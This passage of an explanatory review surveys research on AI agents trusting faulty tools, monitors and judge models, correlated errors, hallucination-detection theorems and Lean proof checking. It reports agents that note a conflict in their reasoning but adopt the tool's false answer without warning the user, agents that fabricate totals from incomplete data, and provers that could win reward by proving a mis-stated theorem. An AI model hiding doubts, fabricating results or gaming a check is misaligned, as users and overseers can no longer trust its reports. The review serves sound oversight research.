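Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools. They ran each tool normally and then altered the part of its result that mattered for the answer.

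The first tool was web search, tested with 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the relevant search results to give a plausible but false answer. For a question about the current German chancellor, for example, the altered results gave the name of a former one, Olaf Scholz. The second tool was a sub-agent, a language model that reads a document and returns a five-sentence summary. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary, so that one summary described the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, as using convolution instead of attention. The third tool, a code executor, ran programs for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided each printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

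They defined two measures:

- The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer uses the false content, out of all cases where a tool returned that content.
- The override rate is the adoption rate for items the model can answer correctly without the tool, meaning in at least two of three attempts.

The override rate is more informative about supervision because it measures how often the tool's wrong result replaces a correct answer that the model could have given on its own. When the model can't answer the question itself, accepting the tool's result is reasonable.

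| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models varied widely around these averages. With the code executor, adoption ranged from 4.9% for Meta's Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. Four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but adopted the wrong number on about half or more of the problems they could solve.

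The models adopted absurd results less often. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, the models still adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and extreme numbers or dates in 36.9% of cases. When an arithmetic result was wrong by a factor of between 2 and 101, they adopted it 24.5% of the time.

The search figures probably make the models' checking look worse than it was. Every relevant result, including those from further searches, gave the same false answer, so a careful person might also have believed it. Relying on search also usually gives correct answers. When the results were correct, six of the models answered 94.2% of the questions correctly. A model also can't determine from its training data alone whether Germany has changed chancellors since its training ended.

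Some overrides are harder to excuse because the correct answer doesn't go out of date, as with arithmetic and historical facts. All 14 models could name Laika, a dog, as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

### Longer tasks and more capable models

The errors had a larger effect when a sub-agent reported on a long document, with an adoption rate of 94.7% and an override rate of 91.9%. Override rates were lower for questions that required several searches (47.3%) and for arithmetic word problems (21.4%). Many practical systems resemble the long-document case, since the supervising model delegates reading to avoid reading the whole text itself.

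Yang and colleagues also combined tools, so that an agent had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Six models completed more than 98% of these tasks when both tools returned correct results. When both returned wrong results, 20% to 26% of the models' answers were correct, depending on the pair of tools.

Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, so the researchers repeated the search test on some of the questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the plausible false answer about half the time. Their override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%, compared with an average of 56.4% for the main group. The researchers did not test these four models with the sub-agent or the code executor, so we don't know whether they would have noticed wrong calculations more often.

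### Doubts that never reach the user

An agent can notice a problem and still give the wrong answer. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when the executor returned wrong results, as if trying to resolve a conflict. Only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content from search or code included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned users far more often than the other models, the figure was 1.5%.

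Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The full reasoning is available for two Qwen models. In the runs where these models adopted a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct number 73% and 64% of the time. Only summaries are available for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 63% of its summaries for search mentioned a conflict. None of the final answers in those cases warned the user.

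Besides missing some errors, these models often notice a conflict but resolve it in the tool's favour without telling the user. It's less clear how far this applies to GPT-5.4 mini and nano, because summaries of their reasoning mentioned a conflict in fewer than 15% of the runs. Those two models may have noticed fewer errors, or the summaries may have left out their doubts.

Whether models accepted a wrong result also depended on how it reached them. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong calculations that came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt, possibly because models treat a user's figure as something to verify and the output of their own code as verification. Presentation mattered much less for search and summaries, probably because the models had no equally good way to work out those answers themselves.

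### Do stronger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri found that deference grew with model size, but in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the larger model in a family usually adopted fewer errors. For example, Google's Gemma 4 adopted 78.9% of the false search answers at 12 billion parameters and 66.0% at 31 billion. One exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which adopted slightly more wrong calculations than the 20-billion-parameter version.

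The experiments disagree partly because they use different measures. Agreement includes papers that the network classified correctly, where following it was the right decision, while adoption covers only wrong results. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 12 to 28 points below the network it consulted, so when agreement rose from 60% to 97% at the next model size, the model had mostly become better at using the network.

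This can't justify the 7-billion-parameter model's results, however. The network was wrong about more than half of the sampled papers, but the agent disagreed with it on only about 2% of the sample. Even if the network was wrong every time the agent disagreed, the agent would still have repeated about 96% of the network's mistakes.

The models also differed in size and in what they knew. The smallest model of known size in the September experiment had 12 billion parameters, more than the largest in the June one. Small models may be able to use a tool's result reliably, while only larger ones know enough to question it. Qwen2.5-7B classified at most 42% of papers correctly from the text alone, so it had little basis for overruling the network, but the later models could solve most of the arithmetic problems unaided. They also adopted fewer false claims about papers published before their training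 ended than about newer ones, which fits this explanation. However, nobody has tested it by measuring how often models across the whole range of sizes adopt wrong results on the same task.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether models make good decisions when they know how reliable a partner is. Each of its 324 scenarios states the rules that govern the partner's performance, the available actions and the cost of each. A model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task or pay for a test. Because the rules are complete, the researchers could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost.

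GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. One frequent mistake was buying tests that weren't worth their price. In one scenario, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected losses from later decisions by only 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 bought an unnecessary test in 29 of 32 scenarios, although it had accepted about half of the false answers in the search experiment. A model that checks too much when a prompt draws attention to a partner's reliability can therefore still check too little when nothing does.

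### A pulse reading that looks normal

In medicine, a supervising model may receive only a conclusion that another program has drawn from sensor data. Guo, Chen and colleagues studied such heart rhythm readings in *When Derived Measurements Mislead* (2026). Many wearable devices measure the pulse by shining light into the skin, and software turns the signal into a label such as "regular". An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is more reliable.

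The researchers selected 300 recordings in which the pulse software reported a regular rhythm but a simultaneous ECG showed an irregular one. Qwen3-8B received the pulse label but not the ECG, and it judged the label trustworthy in all 300 cases.

This was a stress test, and the 100% error rate doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen in practice. The model had no evidence against the label, so better reasoning alone could not have identified the bad readings. The model could only have been cautious about all the readings, including the good ones.

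Misleading context could also cause the opposite error. In 297 other recordings, the pulse reading was correct and the model accepted it when the patient's history was unremarkable. When the researchers added a history of severe heart rhythm problems, the model rejected the reading every time.

The researchers then gave the model an estimate of whether the current reading was reliable. A separate program, trained on paired pulse and ECG recordings, made this estimate from the pulse signal alone. With it, the model corrected 44.8% of its errors on the 300 misleading readings. As a control, the researchers gave the model estimates that belonged to other patients, and it still corrected about 19%. Some of the improvement therefore came from simply receiving an estimate, and the rest from information about the patient's own reading. The model raised few false alarms, asking for unnecessary verification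 of 3.6% of the reliable readings that it had previously used as they were.

### Instructions and labels

The simplest remedy is to change the supervising model's instructions. Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt with six models. The first told the model to compare each result with what it already knew, the second to check conflicting results with more tool calls, and the third to tell the user about conflicts. Each cell below gives accuracy when the results were correct, then the adoption rate for wrong results.

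| Tool | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Comparing reduced adoption most for search and summaries, but it also made the models reject some correct results. Verification preserved accuracy and reduced adoption by 4 to 10 points. Verification might work better in real use. In this experiment, a second search returned the same false answer as the first, and a sub-agent always repeated its summary, so an agent had little chance of finding the truth unless it could work out the answer itself.

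Reliability labels on the search results had a similarly small effect. A "Low" label reduced average adoption of false answers from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "High" label left it almost unchanged at 74.9%. In the pulse experiment, adding a reliability estimate corrected a much larger share of errors, perhaps because the model had to judge the reading itself rather than use it to answer a question.

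Further training did not reliably help. The most successful method showed models pairs of responses to the same false result and trained them to prefer the one that resisted it. Its largest reduction was 4.7 points, for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, whose accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points. Training only on examples of successful answers made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to adopt false results, even when the examples included cases of resisting one.

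### Deciding which tool to believe

Another approach takes the decision away from the agent. Wang and Vemuri built a gate, a simple rule for choosing between two agents' answers. If the known categories of a paper's neighbours were similar enough, the gate used the answer from the agent with the lookup. Otherwise, it used the answer from the agent with the network.

For papers with mostly same-category links, the gate raised accuracy from 71% to 83%. But it also used the lookup in many cases where the neighbours were misleading, and accuracy for papers with few same-category links fell from 29% to 18%. Overall accuracy was 47.5% with the gate and 48.1% without it. In a first run, the gate had appeared to add 7 points, but this gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with five samples.

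A learned gate that also used the network's confidence and the number of links did little better, at 49.6%. These signals don't contain enough information about when the network is wrong. The researchers estimated that even the best gate using them would recover only a sixth to a third of the 17.5-point gap between the agent and the oracle.

Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, let an agent learn from experience which specialist to believe. Their agent answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays with the help of two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. During training, it answers the same question several times. When the specialists disagree, it trusts one in some attempts and the other in the rest, and a correct answer earns a reward. The training method compares each attempt with the others:

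advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the attempts that trusted MedGemma were right and those that trusted Lingshu were wrong, the first group has a positive advantage. Training then makes the agent more likely to trust MedGemma on similar questions.

On 618 questions, the trained agent was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu, the better specialist. An untrained agent that consulted both specialists scored 69.3%, slightly worse than using Lingshu alone. In one example, the untrained agent followed Lingshu's detailed but wrong explanation instead of MedGemma's short, correct answer. EvaluatorGPT had made a similar mistake when it rewarded chemistry answers for their fluency.

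The gain is smaller in conflicts, where exactly one specialist was right. The trained agent chose the right specialist in 63.8% of these cases, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. The specialists' overall scores imply that always choosing Lingshu's answer would have been right about 56% of the time. The agent had learned something about each specialist's strengths, but it still chose the wrong one in more than a third of conflicts. This kind of training also requires questions with known answers, and the agent may need retraining whenever a specialist changes.

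### A second model that monitors tool results

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) added a second language model to watch the first. Their agents worked on 30 tasks that required reading files, querying databases and requesting data from a web server. The researchers made tool calls fail in nine ways, from refusing access to returning a result with some rows missing.

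Four agents answered correctly in 45.6% of 2,100 runs. In another 37.1%, the agent admitted that it couldn't get the data or gave no result. The remaining 17.3% were fabrications, in which the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Agents fabricated most often, 38.3% of the time, when a tool returned incomplete data. For example, an agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the actual total was $48,750. When a tool refused access, agents fabricated only 15.3% of the time, because a refusal doesn't look like data.

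An early version of the monitor judged whether the final answer was fabricated. It was little better than chance, rejecting 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so the researchers moved most of the final check into ordinary code. The code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. In the final check, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges only whether the agent has answered a different question. It also follows the agent's work after an error appears and can suggest another way to proceed. If the monitor rejects an answer, the agent gets one chance to revise it.

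With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Sonnet 4.6 is stronger than any of the four agents, so some of the extra correct answers may come from its advice rather than from better detection. Claude Haiku 4.5 also fabricated less often with the monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

The results also depend heavily on the agent itself. Telling the agents not to invent missing data reduced fabrications to 13.7%, while preventing them from reasoning before they acted increased fabrications to 25.6%. Similarly, in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted false search answers less often than the ordinary versions, by about 18 percentage points.

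The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never intervened, because no error message appeared. Its code also had no error to flag when an agent correctly added up the rows it had received.

The same problem affects systems that check whether an agent reports its tool results faithfully. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes software that creates a signed record of every tool call and compares the agent's claims with it. In a test with planted errors, the software caught 94.2% of references to calls that had never happened. But an agent that accurately repeats a wrong result passes this check. To catch the revenue error, a program would need evidence from outside the result, such as a separate count of the rows in the original table.

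## Why a second model can miss the same errors

A second model can catch an error only if it gets right what the first model got wrong. Developers often hope to ensure this by using a checker from another company or a stronger model. Two studies from 2025, and a 2026 study of a newer kind of checker, found that different models' mistakes overlap much more than chance would produce.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

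Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
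| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

The chance figures assume that a model picks at random among the wrong options. Helm questions have three wrong options, and most Hugging Face questions have nine. All model pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on Helm agreed more often than chance.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met might choose the same ones more often than random picking would predict. These figures therefore don't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same source. Whatever the cause, if both models are prone to the same wrong answer, the second will probably accept it when checking the first.

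The researchers estimated how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement on wrong answers. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. By their estimates, compared with two models of average accuracy, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on wrong answers about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm. Using a checker from another company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. A more accurate checker makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are more likely to match the first model's.

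Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This figure is harder to interpret because a poor human rating would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

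### What shared errors do to a judge's scores

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge answers each question itself and marks another model's answer right if the two match. A hypothetical example shows how shared errors affect the result. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right and the judge gets 80 right:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
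|---|---|---|
| Model right | 55 | 5 |
| Model wrong | 25 | 15 |

The model and the judge are both wrong on 15 questions. At the Helm average of 60%, they give the same wrong answer to 9 of these, and the judge marks all 9 as correct. It misses 9 of the model's 40 errors and catches 77.5%. If the wrong answers matched only by chance, it would miss 5 and catch 87.5%.

The judge accepts 55 + 9 = 64 answers, so it overrates the model by 4 points. In general:

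judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the judge is wrong

The two models' answers match equally often whichever one is the judge, so if they swapped roles, the weaker model would also score the stronger one at 64%, which is 16 points too low. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, and it tended to overrate models from its own company or family most.

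### A similarity score that corrects for accuracy

Measuring agreement only on questions that both models get wrong leaves out the questions that only one gets wrong. Measuring it on all questions is also flawed, because accurate models often agree by both being right. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined a score called CAPA that subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models:

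CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 means complete agreement. A negative score means that they agree less often than independent models. For questions with m options, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right option. If the models output only an answer, without probabilities, a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

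For the two models in the example above, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.507. The observed agreement is 0.64, so CAPA is 0.133 / 0.493, or about 0.27. Some of this similarity comes from choosing the same wrong options, and the rest comes from failing on the same questions. Independent models with these accuracies would both be wrong on only 8 questions, but these two are both wrong on 15.

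When the models' probabilities are available, CAPA uses them instead of each model's top choice. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, then adds the products to get the observed agreement on a question. If one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and the other gives A 49% and B 51%, their top choices differ although their probabilities are almost the same. CAPA counts their agreement as 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.50, while comparing only top choices would give 0.

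### Judges prefer models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself than their accuracy warrants. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions that made sense both with and without answer options, once in each form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

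Judges tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, because a model that resembles a good judge is probably good too. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the free-text answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. The judge therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order. It probably also overrated both by a wide margin, since free-text questions are usually harder than multiple-choice ones.

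A judge model can appear to favor similar models without favoring a familiar style. A judge that has learned a false answer will accept it from any model, and similar models give that answer more often.

The researchers also compared 130 models on two large tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how closely each model resembled those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Errors in the answer keys might explain some of it, because when the key is wrong, two strong models that both answer correctly count as sharing an error.

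The study also found that when a small model labelled the training examples for a larger one, the larger model improved more on tasks where the two had started out less similar. These results are all correlations. The most direct test would be to make a model less similar to its judge while keeping its ability the same, and the study did not do this.

### Small decision models are wrong in the same places

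Models that write text have much in common, so a checker built differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing an explanation.

The researchers compared the two decision models with three fast, lower-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 items, including chemistry answers, health advice and learners' essays, and the researchers used human ratings as the standard. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of its 27 comparisons with them.

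Seven of the nine data sets used graded scales. From each, the researchers took the 12 errors a decision model had been most confident about, 84 in total, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. For Jev's errors, 242 of the 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated the wrong answer. For the Decider's errors, 218 of 252 (86.5%) did.

Judges that are all a little too strict would often agree by chance. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong score to other items with the same criterion and human rating. From this, they expected 50.3% of the verdicts to repeat Jev's errors and 47.9% to repeat the Decider's. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

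The experiment counts any disagreement with human raters as an error, but the raters can be wrong too. Where several people rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. Whether a city is a country's capital is more clear-cut than how good an essay is, so the percentages may not carry over to fact-checking. The Decider also isn't entirely independent of the models it was compared with. Perplexity built it from a Qwen language model, and its training code uses a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna to label some examples.

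Combining the two kinds of judge added little accuracy. In a cascade, the decision model judges every item first and passes the ones it is unsure about to a language model. The cascade can beat the language model alone only on items that the decision model keeps and gets right but the language model would get wrong. In the main experiment, the best cascades starting with Jev had at most 14 such items in any graded data set. Even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight, no cascade of Jev and the lower-priced language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, or 1.7 points with the Decider in place of Jev. Cascades did save money, often matching the best language model for less than half its cost.

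### Why adding checkers soon stops helping

Rao and Callison-Burch also combined judges into a jury and took the median verdict, but the jury was never significantly more accurate than its best member. The gain from majority voting was similarly small in the tests of robot-failure judges.

Arithmetic explains why a few shared errors are enough to limit a panel. Suppose each checker catches 80% of errors, and the system rejects a claim if any checker flags it. Suppose also that 10% of errors fool every checker and that the checkers' other misses are independent:

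| Checkers | Errors caught if all misses are independent | Errors caught if 10% fool every checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

In the last column, the third checker adds one point, and all later checkers together add about a tenth of a point. Each can still add false alarms. A developer choosing a second checker should therefore measure how many of the first checker's misses it catches. That number may have little to do with the second checker's overall accuracy or the company that made it.

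Giving the checker different evidence may help more than using a different model. Two models that learned the same wrong birth date will both accept it from memory, but a checker that reads the birth register doesn't have to rely on what it learned.

### A lower bound on false output

Kalai and colleagues, who explain why training leads to fluent false statements, also proved a theorem that connects producing statements with checking them. The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible outputs, each either valid or an error. A language model assigns each output a probability, and its false-output rate is the total probability of the errors.

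The researchers turn the same model into a checker. Half of the checker's test items are valid outputs drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. If E is the number of possible errors, the checker accepts an output when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The theorem is

false-output rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid outputs. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all accepted outputs together and the probability they have in the training distribution.

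The theorem assumes that the training distribution contains no errors. It applies to any model, but it is informative only when errors greatly outnumber valid outputs and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after the first stage of training, because otherwise the model could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. A second version, for answers to questions, replaces V with the largest number of valid answers to any question and E with the smallest number of wrong ones.

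Half of the test items are valid, so the misclassification rate equals 1 minus the checker's balanced accuracy. A model with a balanced accuracy of 90% must therefore produce false output at a rate of at least 20% minus the two corrections.

The proof considers the checker's two kinds of mistake separately. If the checker accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/E. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so an accepted error adds at least twice as much to the false-output rate as to the misclassification rate.

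Any valid outputs the checker rejects have some total probability in the training distribution. A calibrated model assigns about the same total to all outputs below the cut-off. Each valid output below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/E in the model, so together they account for at most V/E. The model must have assigned the rest of the total to errors.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as with a birthday the model has never seen. Suppose the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the checker rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. Here δ is 0, so the theorem gives a minimum false-output rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

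A related theorem is the source of the prediction that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of them occur only once in training. The theorem subtracts a further term from this minimum, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples and less than 8% with a million. A fifth is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

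Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but that version did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that the general form of its guarantee disappears once the training set is large enough, unless one assumes more about how probable the facts are.

The theorem doesn't limit outside checkers that can open a document or search a database, because its checker uses only the model's own probabilities. It shows that poor checking implies false output, but good checking doesn't guarantee true output. A model that isn't calibrated can also have an error rate below the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never produces a falsehood because it looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know".

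They do warn that search does not prevent every error. If a search finds nothing useful, the usual tests still reward guessing, and search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### When can a detector exist at all?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether any program could reliably detect that a model produces false statements. It assumes a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. One of these worlds is real, but the detector isn't told which. The detector receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a statement is true in a given possible world and whether the model would produce it.

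After each statement, the detector guesses whether everything the model can produce is true. It succeeds if it eventually stops guessing wrong, however long that takes.

The first theorem states that such a detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if some program can identify the real world from true statements alone. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s, and it is solvable for few lists of worlds.

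One half of the proof is simple. A program that has identified the real world can search all possible statements for one that the model would produce but is false in that world. If the model ever errs, the program will find an example.

The other half turns a detector into an identifier. For each possible world, the program runs the detector on an imaginary model that produces exactly the statements true in that world. If a world leaves out something true, the stream of true statements eventually contradicts it. If a world contains everything true plus some falsehoods, true statements never contradict it, but the detector eventually flags the imaginary model as wrong. The program chooses the first world on its list that passes both tests, and eventually this is the real one.

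True examples alone may not be enough for a detector to catch a model's errors. Suppose a magazine either stopped after some issue or will continue forever, and a model generates the claim that every issue number exists. The detector receives only true statements such as "issue 12 appeared". If the magazine continues forever, the detector must eventually label the claim true. By then it has received statements about only finitely many issues, and it could have received the same statements if the magazine had stopped at the latest of them. If the statements then mention no new issues for long enough, the detector must change its label to false, and when they mention new issues again, it must change it back. Some order of statements can keep it switching forever.

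In the second theorem, the detector also receives labelled errors, so every possible statement eventually appears with a label, true or false. A detector then exists for any such list of worlds. It declares that the model errs as soon as it reads a statement labelled false that the model would produce. If the model can produce a falsehood, that statement will eventually appear with its label. In the magazine example, the detector declares an error when it reads "issue 13 appeared" labelled false.

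Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert-labelled examples are essential for detecting false output. Their theorem supports this only loosely, because no group of experts could label every possible statement. The researchers leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

Both theorems also concern a different task from fact-checking. Their detector decides whether a model ever errs, so it treats a model that makes one false statement in a billion the same as one that constantly makes things up. A fact-checker judges one claim at a time and can be useful without being perfect. If it finds a reliable document that contradicts the claim, that document is in effect a label for the claim.

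True statements can reveal errors when a question has exactly one right answer. For example, a person's actual birthday rules out the other 364 dates. If every question in every possible world has only one right answer, true statements eventually contradict all the wrong worlds, and the impossibility no longer holds. The difficulty remains for open-ended lists, such as which papers exist.

### Checking can be easier than producing

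These results don't rule out a checker that is better at its job than the model it checks, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues is consistent with this. Under its conditions, a model that rarely produces falsehoods must also be good at classifying statements as true or false, but a good classifier may still produce many falsehoods.

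The evidence is strongest for tasks where a program can check the answer against a formal rule without solving the problem again, such as completing a Sudoku or writing a formal proof.

The broken-calculator experiment offers some support for language models as checkers, although many of the wrong results were easy to spot from how they looked.

The evidence on factual recall is mixed. The models in *The Future of Facts* recognised new facts early but also kept accepting outdated ones.

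The advantage of checking an answer over producing one is doubtful when the checker needs the same knowledge as the model it checks, as GPT-4 did when it graded chemistry answers. A judge that answers a multiple-choice question itself and compares the results gets no benefit even where checking is easier than answering, and it accepts every error it shares with the other model. Goel and colleagues suggest that, in training, the advantage may be larger when the two models are less alike, but they did not test this.

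## Mathematical proofs: formal checkers and language-model reviewers

A program can check a mathematical proof against formal rules only if someone has written the proof as code. Most proofs are still written in ordinary language, and researchers have begun to use language models to review them. Both kinds of checker now handle research mathematics on a large scale.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its trusted part, the kernel, is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might write the numbers as a = 2k and b = 2m, then give k + m as half of a + b. The kernel confirms that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). If the proof gave k + 2m instead, the kernel would reject it, however convincing the accompanying explanation.

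Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so an unreliable language model can make thousands of attempts and the wrong ones waste only computing time. Lean does let a writer fill a gap with the word "sorry" or add a new axiom, so anyone relying on a Lean proof should check for both. If neither is present, the kernel catches every invalid step, barring a bug in the kernel itself. But Lean can check only proofs that someone has written in its formal language.

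Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a specialist model that writes proofs for this kind of check. It learned partly by trial and error, and needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Gemini translated about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, from ordinary language into Lean statements. AlphaProof can also train on variants of a hard problem before trying it again. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Later Lean provers have gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition.

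The lecture notes claim that kernel checking completely eliminates hallucinations. That is true of the steps in the proof, but the kernel has access only to the Lean statement, not the original problem. If Gemini mistranslated a practice problem, the harm was probably small, since AlphaProof could still learn valid steps from proving a different statement. But such a proof is no use to someone who wants the original problem solved.

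### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture, posed in 1742, is that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here are two attempts to write the last part in Lean, where ∃ means "there exist", ℕ is the set of natural numbers, ∧ means "and", and → means "if the left side is true, so is the right":

```
∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n
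```

The first line is correct. For n = 8, a proof has to supply two primes that add up to 8, such as 3 and 5. The second line differs by one symbol and requires the two numbers to add up to n only if both are prime. Zero isn't prime, so choosing p = 0 and q = 0 satisfies it for every n. Lean would accept this proof because it is valid, but it proves nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

A prover rewarded when its proofs are accepted will find such statements very easy to prove. The Lean statement therefore has to be compared with the original, usually by a language model.

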